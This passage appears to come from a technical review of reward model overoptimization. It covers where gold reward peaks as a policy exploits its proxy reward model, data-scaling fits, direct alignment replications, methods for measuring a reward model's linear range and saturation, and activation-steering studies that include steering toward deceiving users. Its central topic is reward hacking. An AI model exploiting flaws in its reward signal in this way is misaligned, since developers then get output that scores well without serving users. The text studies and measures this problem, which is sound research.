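With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the formula gives an n of about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, n falls to 7. These values are only a rough guide to where accuracy starts to fall, not the exact n at which it peaks. The formula uses only the spread of scores among labeled right and wrong answers, so a peak of this kind could be predicted without looking at hidden states.

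The size of a proxy's worst error does not determine where true reward peaks, or whether it peaks at all. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with two small artificial examples, in which the proxies have the same maximum error but on different outputs. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare at the start. Under an idealized form of KL-penalized training, true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common. Even a much more restricted kind of optimization exploits that error, and true reward ends at 0.04. Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible outcomes as selection becomes stronger: true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

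A peak in gold reward is not, on its own, evidence that responses have left the region where the reward model is linear, or even the region its training data covers.

### The peak and the first departure

Noise reduces the slope of gold reward from the start, so its effect has no onset. Distribution shift has little effect at first, then pulls gold reward below the line predicted by its early slope. Overoptimization could be said to begin either where gold reward first clearly departs from that line or where it peaks, when the growing loss cancels the gain from further optimization.

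For best-of-n, the formula gives the distance between the point where gold reward departs from its early slope and the point where it peaks. The early slope predicts a gold reward of αd, and the actual value is lower by βd², a fraction βd/α of the prediction. This fraction reaches a tenth at d = 0.1 · α/β, which is one fifth of d*. Because KL divergence is d², gold reward is 10% below the prediction at only 4% of the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak is at 6 nats, this happens at 0.24 nats, between best-of-2 and best-of-3.

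The peak is the more useful definition for a developer because optimizing past it makes the responses worse, so "onset" still refers to the peak here. The departure point corresponds more closely to linear range, since both are distances at which something differs from a first-order prediction by a set fraction. But it is hard to measure because it requires an accurate early slope, which means resolving small differences in gold reward at very small doses. For reinforcement learning, the published formula has no finite early slope, so the slope would have to be estimated from the data.

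If the best-of-n formula is exact, the departure point is always one fifth of the way to the peak, so it adds no information. A shortfall of fixed size is more informative, because the dose at which gold reward has fallen that far below its early line, √(shortfall/β), depends only on β, while the peak also depends on α. Two reward models with the same β could therefore become unreliable at the same rate, but the one with the stronger initial signal (larger α) would peak later. A measurement inside the reward model might predict how fast error grows but still predict the peak poorly.

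### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but they found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

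In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for a rule with a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on the Qwen3 family of open models, had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and split each set into 300 pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons, M, by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, starting from two prompts and 600 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, which allows best-of-n up to about 8 nats.

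For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gain in gold reward at any n and fitted it with a constant plus a multiple of a function of M. The square root of log M fit best overall. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The pattern also held when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, and under exponential tilting, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 responses.

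The result is convincing evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact form. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it fit slightly better than √log M, explaining 95.4% against 95.1%. The two forms are hard to distinguish because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Curves matched at both ends of that range differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

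The square root comes from the ceiling on gold reward described earlier, which grows roughly as √log M when the KL budget is large. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, they rank those responses completely. For large budgets, a policy that chooses the best of these responses relevant to the prompt achieves a gain within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow as the logarithm of the amount of data, M. A smaller budget would miss some of the available improvement, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. For best-of-n, KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the best n should grow in proportion to M.

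The experiments give this rule only some indirect support, because the fits are to the height of the peak, not its location. Under the best-of-n formula, that height is α · d* / 2. If we assume that α does not change with the amount of data, a height that grows as √log M implies that d* does too, so the KL divergence at the peak grows as log M. A direct test would be simple, since the same experiments also show the n at which each proxy peaked.

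The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls, because a ceiling that levels off does not force a decline. The theory's proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that proxy raises gold reward, on average, by exactly as much as it raises proxy reward, so gold reward would plateau. A real reward model differs from this ideal proxy when it gives high scores to responses about which its training data contain little information. The data-size law therefore roughly predicts when the useful signal runs out, but how gold reward changes after that depends on how the reward model extrapolates.

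In October 2026, Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from more data using different models. With best-of-64, gold reward did not match 42% of the gain in proxy reward for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. They saw no fall in gold reward up to n = 256, or about 4.5 nats. Selection that weak may not have reached the peak, so their best-of-n curves give only a lower limit on the onset of overoptimization.

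### Other training methods and replications

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. This works because the optimum of KL-penalized training is an exponentially tilted policy, so a policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference policy imply a reward for every response. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset. This rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In runs that allowed a large KL divergence, it often peaked after only a quarter of one pass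 through the data.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted them about equally well. This suggests that the rise and fall in gold reward is more general than either formula, and that a peak calculated from a formula is only as reliable as the data on both sides of it.

Model size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergence under the same settings and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The two results may be compatible. In direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked earlier with small proxies.

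Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues also found no discernible relationship between accuracy on held-out comparisons and the quality of the trained policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained against them. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence in the other direction, that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. Held-out accuracy is thus an obvious baseline for judging any measurement of linearity, but apparently not a strong predictor.

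Two recent replications with reinforcement learning reached different results at similar amounts of optimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and PPO with a very weak KL penalty. Gold reward fell sharply and became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. They then repeated the process, each time collecting new comparisons from the latest policy, retraining the proxy on all the comparisons so far, and restarting policy training from the reference policy. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though some overoptimization remained.

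The earlier formula predicts a benefit from repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k with unchanged coefficients, and the distances add up, gold reward rises by an extra β · d · log k and peaks at k times the distance. Wolf and colleagues did not test this prediction, since their best method returned to the reference policy each round, so the distances did not add up.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, gold reward reached a plateau. Their policies and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the policies ended between 112 and 261 nats from the reference policy. Gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to the end of training, which the team attributes to the KL penalty. Yet 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. In one run, gold reward was highest at step 370 of 600, but the later decline was too small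 to distinguish from noise. On a plateau, the location of the measured peak depends largely on noise, but the departure from the early slope is real and can still be measured.

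## Measuring how far a reward model's score stays linear

Researchers can measure linear range with only a reward model and some responses. If linear range predicted where gold reward peaks, they could find the peak without measuring gold reward at many doses. No one appears to have published a measurement of linear range in a reward model. Most of the necessary methods and most of the evidence come from work on language models that generate text.

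### Three uses of the word "linear"

People use "linear" for three different properties of a reward model:

- The readout is exactly linear in the last hidden state.
- The network below the readout is only locally linear. Like any smooth function, it is close to a straight line over short enough distances, and linear range measures how short.
- A concept such as length is linear if the network represents it as a direction, meaning that the hidden state moves in roughly the same way whenever a text has more of it.

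None of these implies another. For example, length might correspond to a direction at a middle layer, but the score might rise along that direction for only a short distance and then fall.

### The procedure

1. Run the reward model on a prompt and response, and save the final token's hidden state, z, at a chosen layer.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the score with respect to z. It gives the slope of the score in every direction.
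3. Choose a direction v of unit length, replace z with z + t·v for increasing distances t, and recompute the layers above each time.
4. Compare the actual change in score with the first-order prediction, t·(g·v):

relative error = |r(z + t·v) − r(z) − t·(g·v)| / |t·(g·v)|

5. Record the smallest t at which the error reaches 10%. This is the linear range at z along v. Repeat for many responses and take the median.

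The 10% threshold is a convention. For short distances, the actual change is about t·(g·v) + ½·c·t², where c is the curvature of the score along v. The relative error is then t·|c| / (2·|g·v|), which reaches 10% at

t ≈ 0.2 · |g·v| / |c|.

Linear range therefore depends on the ratio of slope to curvature. With a curvature of 0.1, reducing the slope from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the linear range from 1 to 0.1, even though the score is flatter. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the slope along the gradient, so the linear range can be tiny where the score hardly changes. It helps to also record the distance at which the linear prediction is wrong by a fixed amount, such as 0.1 standard deviations of proxy reward.

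The formula shows what the linear range depends on, but it can't replace taking the actual steps and measuring the error. Interpretability researchers often use the same first-order estimate in attribution patching, which predicts the effect of swapping one activation for another. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines the estimate's error exactly as in the numerator above. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), the true error differed from measures of local curvature by factors of 2 to 66 and was almost uncorrelated with them.

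One case has an exact answer, which is useful for checking code. Reward models built on Llama or Qwen usually rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the readout. Suppose z is the state just before this rescaling, v is perpendicular to z, and τ is t divided by the length of z. Ignoring a constant factor, the score is

(a + b·τ) / √(1 + τ²),

where a and b measure how strongly the readout responds to the directions of z and v. The first-order prediction for the change is b·τ. If a is zero, the actual change falls 10% short at τ = 0.48. If a equals b, it does so at τ = 0.17. So the rescaling alone limits the linear range to a fraction of the state's length, before any other layer adds curvature.

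Rounding can also spoil the measurement. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 8 and 16 in increments of 0.0625. Rounding this coarse can hide the effect of a small step, so the calculation should use 32-bit numbers.

An earlier method measured linear range exactly, in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, showed that the distance to the nearest switch is the smallest value, over all units, of

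|unit's input| / |gradient of that input|.

They also described a binary search for the farthest point along a chosen direction at which the same units are still on. Modern reward models have smooth units, normalization and attention, so they have no exact boundary of this kind. Such a boundary would also be too strict for predicting scores, because one unit switching on or off ends the linear region even if the score barely changes.

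### Choices that change the result

The linear range depends on which layer is edited. It is infinite at the readout's input and should generally get shorter at lower layers, because the edit passes through more nonlinear steps. The lowest layers are also a poor choice because the final token's state there contains little information about the rest of the response. It seems reasonable to test a few middle and upper layers and report a separate result for each.

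The procedure edits only the last token's hidden state, whereas a different response changes the hidden states at every token. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the last token's state affects the answers of Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model. They used 187 rewritten multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong after answering the originals correctly. Replacing the last token's state at layer 54 with the one from the original question restored the right answer in 80.7% of cases. A similar swap between two responses would show how much of the difference in their reward model scores depends on the last token's state.

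Each measurement should start from the hidden state of a real response. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2's output is less sensitive to edits of the activations it produces from text than to edits of synthetic ones. An average of many hidden states is also synthetic, so measuring from each response and taking the median is better than measuring once from the average.

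**Direction.** The score increases fastest along the gradient, but there may be no text that moves the state that way. Random directions provide a baseline. The difference between the average states of optimized and reference responses is the direction most relevant to overoptimization. Developers can estimate it with best-of-n before training a policy, though reinforcement learning may move the state in a different direction.

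In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) edited early hidden states in six language models in different directions and recorded how far each edit had to go before a late layer's state changed by a set amount. By one measure, the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. They first used one threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately, so they set a threshold for each pair of directions instead. They also used a good control, the average difference between randomly paired texts, which has the natural spread of real activations but no particular meaning.

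A policy usually changes several features at once, so their results on mixed directions are also relevant. Directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, were more sensitive than mixtures of two. They model this with an exponent of about 2.3, where 2 would mean no difference. For two equally sensitive directions, a step along an even mixture must then be about 5% longer to have the same effect, which is small compared with the differences between individual directions.

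Linear range should be a Mahalanobis distance, like D, because raw distance is a poor measure of how unusual the edited state is. Suppose states have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and v points halfway between them. A unit step along v has a Mahalanobis length of 0.71, because it moves the state 0.71 standard deviations along the narrow axis. Dividing the step by the standard deviation along v would give only 0.14, which understates the change. To estimate the spread in thousands of dimensions, researchers need either more responses than dimensions or a correction for having fewer.

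Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the hidden state toward the chosen direction instead of adding a vector to it. Rotation keeps the state's length constant. For distances up to about a tenth of that length, the two methods give nearly the same edited state. Beyond that they diverge, so researchers who report a linear range should state which method they used.

### How well first-order predictions work in language models

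Hu and colleagues tested this kind of first-order prediction on changes as large as those that real edits to text produce. They rewrote 399 multiple-choice questions in six ways each and used the gradient halfway through Qwen3-32B's layers to predict how each rewrite would change the model's margin for the right answer. The prediction scored 0.683 at ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's margin on the original question scored 0.869, with no information about the rewrite. The prediction almost never showed the right answer losing its lead, though this happened in 193 of 2,394 cases.

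Curvature is one possible reason for the failure, and ignoring all tokens but the last is another. The two can be separated by averaging the gradient along the whole path from one state to the other, because

r(z + t·v) − r(z) = ∫₀ᵗ g(z + s·v) · v ds

holds exactly, however curved the score is. In a later experiment at layer 54, Hu and colleagues found that this average predicted the effect of an edit better than the gradient at a single point. A larger gap remained between the effect of the edit and that of the full rewrite. Both causes therefore seem to matter, and a long linear range at the final token would not guarantee good predictions about real text.

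Normalization doesn't seem to be the main source of the curvature in GPT-2, though it is an obvious candidate. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that first-order estimates were about as accurate in GPT-2 Small as in a version fine-tuned to work without normalization.

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) report more favorable evidence in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. They compared a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes relating each output to each input, across different texts. An exactly linear layer would have the same Jacobian everywhere. They sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for texts on the same subject.

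A high similarity score is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because it compares the directions in which a layer's output moves most, and how strongly, but not which input changes cause those movements. Two Jacobians could have a perfect score of 1 and still give different predictions for the same edit. A reward model's score also depends on many layers in sequence, so small differences can compound.

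Skifstad and colleagues also bound the error of a linear prediction for one layer. If the state moves a distance t, the error is at most ½·L·t², where L is a constant for that layer. They estimated L from the largest errors they saw, and the resulting bound on the state's drift held in all ten test runs. A controller kept pulling the state back toward a target in those runs, so they don't show whether the bound would hold when optimization keeps pushing the state outward.

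*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) reports a much more exact kind of linearity. For a given input, Golden freezes the nonlinear parts of a language model, such as the attention weights and normalization scale factors, at the values they take on that input. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output to about one part in a million.

Golden notes that this exact match does not extend to neighboring inputs. The Swish function, x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid is the logistic function, shows why. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881, and freezing it gives the map 0.881x, which is exactly right at 2. Moving to x = 3 raises the true output by 1.096. The frozen map predicts a rise of 0.881, which is 20% too low, because it leaves out how the sigmoid changes with x. The ordinary slope at 2 includes that change and predicts 1.091. For any nonzero input and any output,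 some linear map takes one to the other, so an exact match at a single input is not evidence of local linearity.

### Flat regions with sharp borders

The first-order prediction can also fail abruptly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*) took the hidden states of two texts after a language model's first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the texts had different likely continuations, the final layer's hidden state barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. When the texts were similar, such as ones ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the space of hidden states consists of stable regions with sharp borders. The jumps grew sharper with model size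 and training, and models with random weights showed almost none.

These regions seem to be much larger than the cells in which a piecewise-linear network is exactly linear. Along a path that crossed one border between regions, hundreds or thousands of units changed sign in the last layer alone. Janiak and colleagues call this evidence indirect because they did not measure the size or number of the regions.

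Later work mostly supports the finding. Janiak and colleagues had seen no such regions in Gemma, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found similar insensitivity to small edits in all six of their models, including Gemma-2-9B. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) examined Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found a barrier, a zone where small moves have large effects, between pairs of states from real text, but none between synthetic states with the same average and spread. Barrier height separated the two kinds of pair almost perfectly, scoring between 0.938 and 0.996 on the scale used above.

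So there is good evidence that the regions exist, but their size is still uncertain. The experiments also used short texts (5 tokens in one case and 10 in another) or removed most of the context, whereas reward models often score responses of several hundred tokens.

If reward models have such regions too, a short linear range might mean only that a border is near. Inside a flat region, the near-zero gradient correctly predicts almost no change, but it does not predict the jump at the border. Most reward models start as language models, so they may well inherit these regions. But training on comparisons could smooth them out, because a score has to change gradually. The procedure above would settle this if researchers look at the whole curve as well as the distance at which the error reaches 10%.

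### What is known about reward models

The best evidence from reward models concerns concepts represented as directions, such as the length direction that Fein and colleagues removed. They also tested their five reward models for biases toward confident wording, answers in certain positions, agreement with the user, and the writing styles of particular language models.

To test whether a bias lay along one direction, they trained a linear classifier to detect it from the last hidden state, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained a second classifier. If a single direction carries the bias, the second classifier should do little better than chance (0.5).

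| Bias | Reward model | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Confident wording | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.931 | 0.561 |
| Answer position | Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.935 | 0.524 |
| Length | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |

In the smallest Skywork model, length seems to occupy several directions. Agreement with the user and writing style were harder to detect from the start, with first scores of 0.491 to 0.771 for agreement and 0.659 to 0.850 for style, and removing a direction did not consistently help. Removing the agreement direction could even make results worse. On school mathematics, it raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a user's wrong suggestion from 75.6% to 88.7% in cases where the model could identify the right answer without a suggestion. In cases where it could not, the rate at which it preferred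 a correct suggestion fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

Fein and colleagues' results are useful for choosing directions to test at lower layers, but they do not measure linear range because they come from the last layer, where the linear range is infinite in every direction. In most of these models, a single direction represents length or confident wording reasonably well, but it represents flattery poorly. Even a good direction may work only in part of the activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes the activations of two language models as a set of regions, each with its own directions, instead of using one set of directions for the whole space.

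*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each token contributes to a reward model's score for a reasoning step. Computing this exactly requires replacing each token with a blank one and running the model again. The paper instead multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two tokens' input vectors, which gives estimates for all tokens from one forward and one backward pass. This method depends on the score being close to linear over the full change from the original token to the blank one.

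Training with these estimates raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 28.8% to 40.3%. The estimates can be useful here without being accurate, because the method uses only their relative sizes. A version that also used their signs did worse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates can be noisy, and keep the original score as a baseline to limit the harm. Comparing the estimates with the score changes from actually replacing each token would be a good first test of a reward model's linear range, since it takes only one extra run per token.

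### Linearity far from the training data

A long linear range is not evidence that the score is accurate. For example, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU image classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from their training data.

The reason is that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many cells and is exactly linear within each. A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters a cell it never leaves. There, the score of each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead grows without limit and the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead that starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance gives confidence above 99.99% after 20 units. *A Unified Survey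 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that real images have bounded pixel values, so confidence cannot become arbitrarily high in practice. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to have low confidence on inputs far from the data.

Most reward models are transformers, in which each layer normalizes its input before processing it, then adds the result to the hidden state. Far along a straight line, the normalized input hardly changes, so the layer adds nearly the same vector at every point. Finlayson and colleagues found this when they tried straight paths, and used circles instead. A hidden state that steering has pushed far out can therefore appear to have a long linear range just because the state vector is long. If the reward model also normalizes the state before the readout, the score levels off at these distances, however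 large the edit.

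## Measuring saturation, and what activation steering shows about it

Linear range measures how soon a score curves, whether up or down. Saturation is the flattening of a score as the dose grows. During optimization, the proxy can saturate, meaning that further changes to the policy's answers barely raise the reward model's score, and so can gold reward, when further changes barely improve the answers.

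Either can happen without the other. In the familiar case, the score keeps rising with length after readers stop benefiting. In the reverse case, the score flattens at 100 tokens but readers benefit from longer answers up to 300 tokens, so training stops favoring longer answers too early.

Measurements inside the reward model can detect saturation of the proxy but not of gold reward. If two groups of judges agreed on every collected comparison but disagreed about answers longer than any in the data, training on either group's judgments would produce the same reward model, with the same hidden states and linear range. But gold reward would peak at different doses for the two groups. So only experiments can show whether the proxy and gold reward tend to saturate at related doses.

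Researchers can measure saturation of the proxy by computing the slope of its score along a chosen direction and dividing it by the slope at the starting response. A ratio near 1 means no saturation, and a ratio near 0 means the score is flat. This ratio is more informative than the proxy reward during training, which can also level off because the policy has run out of higher-scoring responses or because the KL penalty offsets further gains.

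### The ceiling that normalization sets

The rescaling step before the readout puts an exact limit on the score. In Llama and Qwen models, this step is root-mean-square (RMS) normalization. It divides the hidden state z by the root mean square of its entries, which is ‖z‖/√H for a state with H entries and length ‖z‖. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With γ for the vector of gains and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the last hidden state is

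h = √H · γ ⊙ z / ‖z‖.

Substituting this into r = w · h and grouping the gains with the readout's weights gives

r = √H · (w ⊙ γ) · z / ‖z‖ = √H · ‖w ⊙ γ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between z and w ⊙ γ. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the score can never exceed √H · ‖w ⊙ γ‖ in size. Developers can compute this ceiling from the weights alone, without running the model. If the readout adds a bias, or if the developers have shifted the scores to center them, they need to undo that before comparing a score with the ceiling.

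Dividing a score by the ceiling gives a fraction f, equal to cos θ. As z rotates toward w ⊙ γ, the score rises at a rate proportional to √(1 − f²), so f also measures how much normalization has flattened the score. The slope is 0.5% below its maximum when the score is at 10% of the ceiling, and 10% below when the score is at about 44%. The length of z has no effect at this step. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar division in steered language models, where the angle of the activation controls the concept and its length helps determine whether the text stays usable at high strengths.

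The ceiling may be too high to matter. According to Hong and colleagues, the readout's weights start as random draws with variance 1/(H+1), which gives w a length of about 1. If the gains are also 1 and H is 4,096, the ceiling is 64. This is only a rough guide, because training changes both w and γ and developers have to compute the real value for each model. A response with a score of 5 would be at 8% of this ceiling, where normalization has reduced the slope by 0.3%. If the reference policy's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the normal approximation would put the ceiling at 2,048 nats. The training runs described earlier, in which gold reward leveled off or fell, mostly ended below 300 nats.

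The formula also assumes that z can point in any direction, but real text produces a much narrower set of states. Suppose the hidden states of all responses share a common component that makes up 90% of their squared length. The part that varies then has √0.1, or about 32%, of the total length. With a ceiling of 64, the score can move at most about 20 points either way from the value the common component gives it. The best score found by searching for high-scoring text gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Reporting scores relative to both this bound and the ceiling would be more informative than using the ceiling alone.

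### The fading Bradley–Terry gradient

Bradley–Terry training produces a different kind of saturation, in the training signal. When the preferred response scores Δ higher than the rejected one, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. This magnitude shrinks quickly as Δ grows.

| Lead | Predicted preference | Gradient weight | Judgments needed to estimate the lead |
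|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.269 | 20 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.047 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | about 600 |

The last column is the number of independent judgments of one pair needed to estimate its lead with a standard error of 0.5, where the standard error is approximately 1/√(N · σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ))). A lead of 5 requires about 600 judgments. Few datasets contain close to that many for a single pair, so whether a lead is 5 or 7 depends almost entirely on how the network generalizes from other pairs.

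*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the gradient as largest for pairs with similar scores, but that is true only among correctly ranked pairs. For misranked pairs, the gradient weight is above 0.5 and approaches 1 as the score gap grows.

The weight never reaches zero, so leads can keep growing. If all judges agree about a pair, its lead grows at a rate roughly proportional to exp(−Δ), so it increases with the logarithm of training time. Ten times as much training adds about 2.3 points. Growth stops if judges disagree. For example, if 75% of them prefer one response, the loss is lowest at a lead of log 3, or about 1.1. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes excessive growth of these leads as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models and adds a penalty that gives the loss a finite optimum. Hong and colleagues found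 that training also spreads out the lengths of the last hidden states, and they consider this the main reason reward models generalize poorly. RMS normalization limits this spread because it keeps the length of h between √H times the smallest absolute gain and √H times the largest.

Where the gradient shrinks, the score could continue in a straight line, level off or steepen with little effect on the loss. A developer therefore can't find this region by looking for a bend in the score, but can find it by checking how many training pairs have leads that large.

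Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update also depends on the distance between the two hidden states. For the readout's weights,

size of gradient = (1 − σ(Δ)) · ‖h_A − h_B‖.

This is exact and follows directly from r = w · h. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper bound, which assumes that responses with similar last hidden states also react similarly to changes in the network's weights. That is a strong assumption, because two different texts could have the same last hidden state and still react differently, and the bound would then wrongly give a gradient of zero. The experimental evidence is more convincing, since the gradient grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly equal leads.

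A pair's gradient shrinks as its lead grows, and the distance between its hidden states rarely makes up for this. For a pair with a lead of 5 to have as large a gradient on the readout as a pair with a lead of 1, its hidden states would have to be 40 times as far apart. Distance matters more among pairs with similar leads. On RewardBench, a set of test comparisons, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the smallest gradients. When Xie and colleagues reweighted training pairs by the inverse of their distance, accuracy on reasoning rose by more than 5% in some settings. Ordinary training therefore seems to shape the score most along directions that separate very different texts, which probably include length and style, and less along those that separate a correct solution from a nearly identical wrong one.

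### Dose and response in activation steering

Activation steering provides the nearest thing to a measured dose–response curve, with the steering strength, m, as the dose. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including talking like a pirate, deceiving the user and double spacing. For each behavior, the steering vector was the average difference in layer 15 activations between prompts that encouraged it and prompts that did not. They added this vector at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance.

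Trait expression rose with steering strength up to a low to moderate level, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at high strengths. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all trials, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak prompted the model to show the behavior. A few traits, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples tolerated higher strengths before quality collapsed, much as reward models trained on more comparisons tolerate more optimization.

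Coherence can collapse over a narrow range of steering strengths. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses from Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence test at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3, and only 4 did at strength 5.

A falling trait score could mean that the model's inclination toward the trait has weakened, or only that its text has become too garbled to express the trait. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities by measuring the probabilities that a model gives to two prepared answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities measures preference for the trait, and their sum measures utility, the likelihood that the model still gives a sensible answer of either kind. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds of preference changed almost linearly at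 low steering strengths, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined as steering grew stronger in either direction. The curves had similar shapes when the team scaled changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector.

Xu and colleagues explain this with an activation manifold, the region of activation space that ordinary text produces. Later layers process states in this region reliably, and steering moves the state out of it. For positive strengths, they model the preference as

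log-odds = (k·m + b) · V(m) + c, with V(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / ℓ²)^(−q).

Here V is the validity of the steered state. It is 1 on the manifold and decays toward zero away from it. The constant m₀ is the strength at which the state is back on the manifold, ℓ sets the distance over which validity decays, q sets how steeply it decays, and k, b and c are fitted constants. The formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings.

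That is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the explanation. The formula has six adjustable constants for positive strengths alone, and the fits don't use measured distance from the manifold. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some separate support for the explanation. They estimated that ordinary activations lie on a curved surface, and steering along curved paths generally worked better than in straight lines in two small language models. But their estimate deliberately lengthens paths through regions with little data, so it partly measures how sparse the data are.

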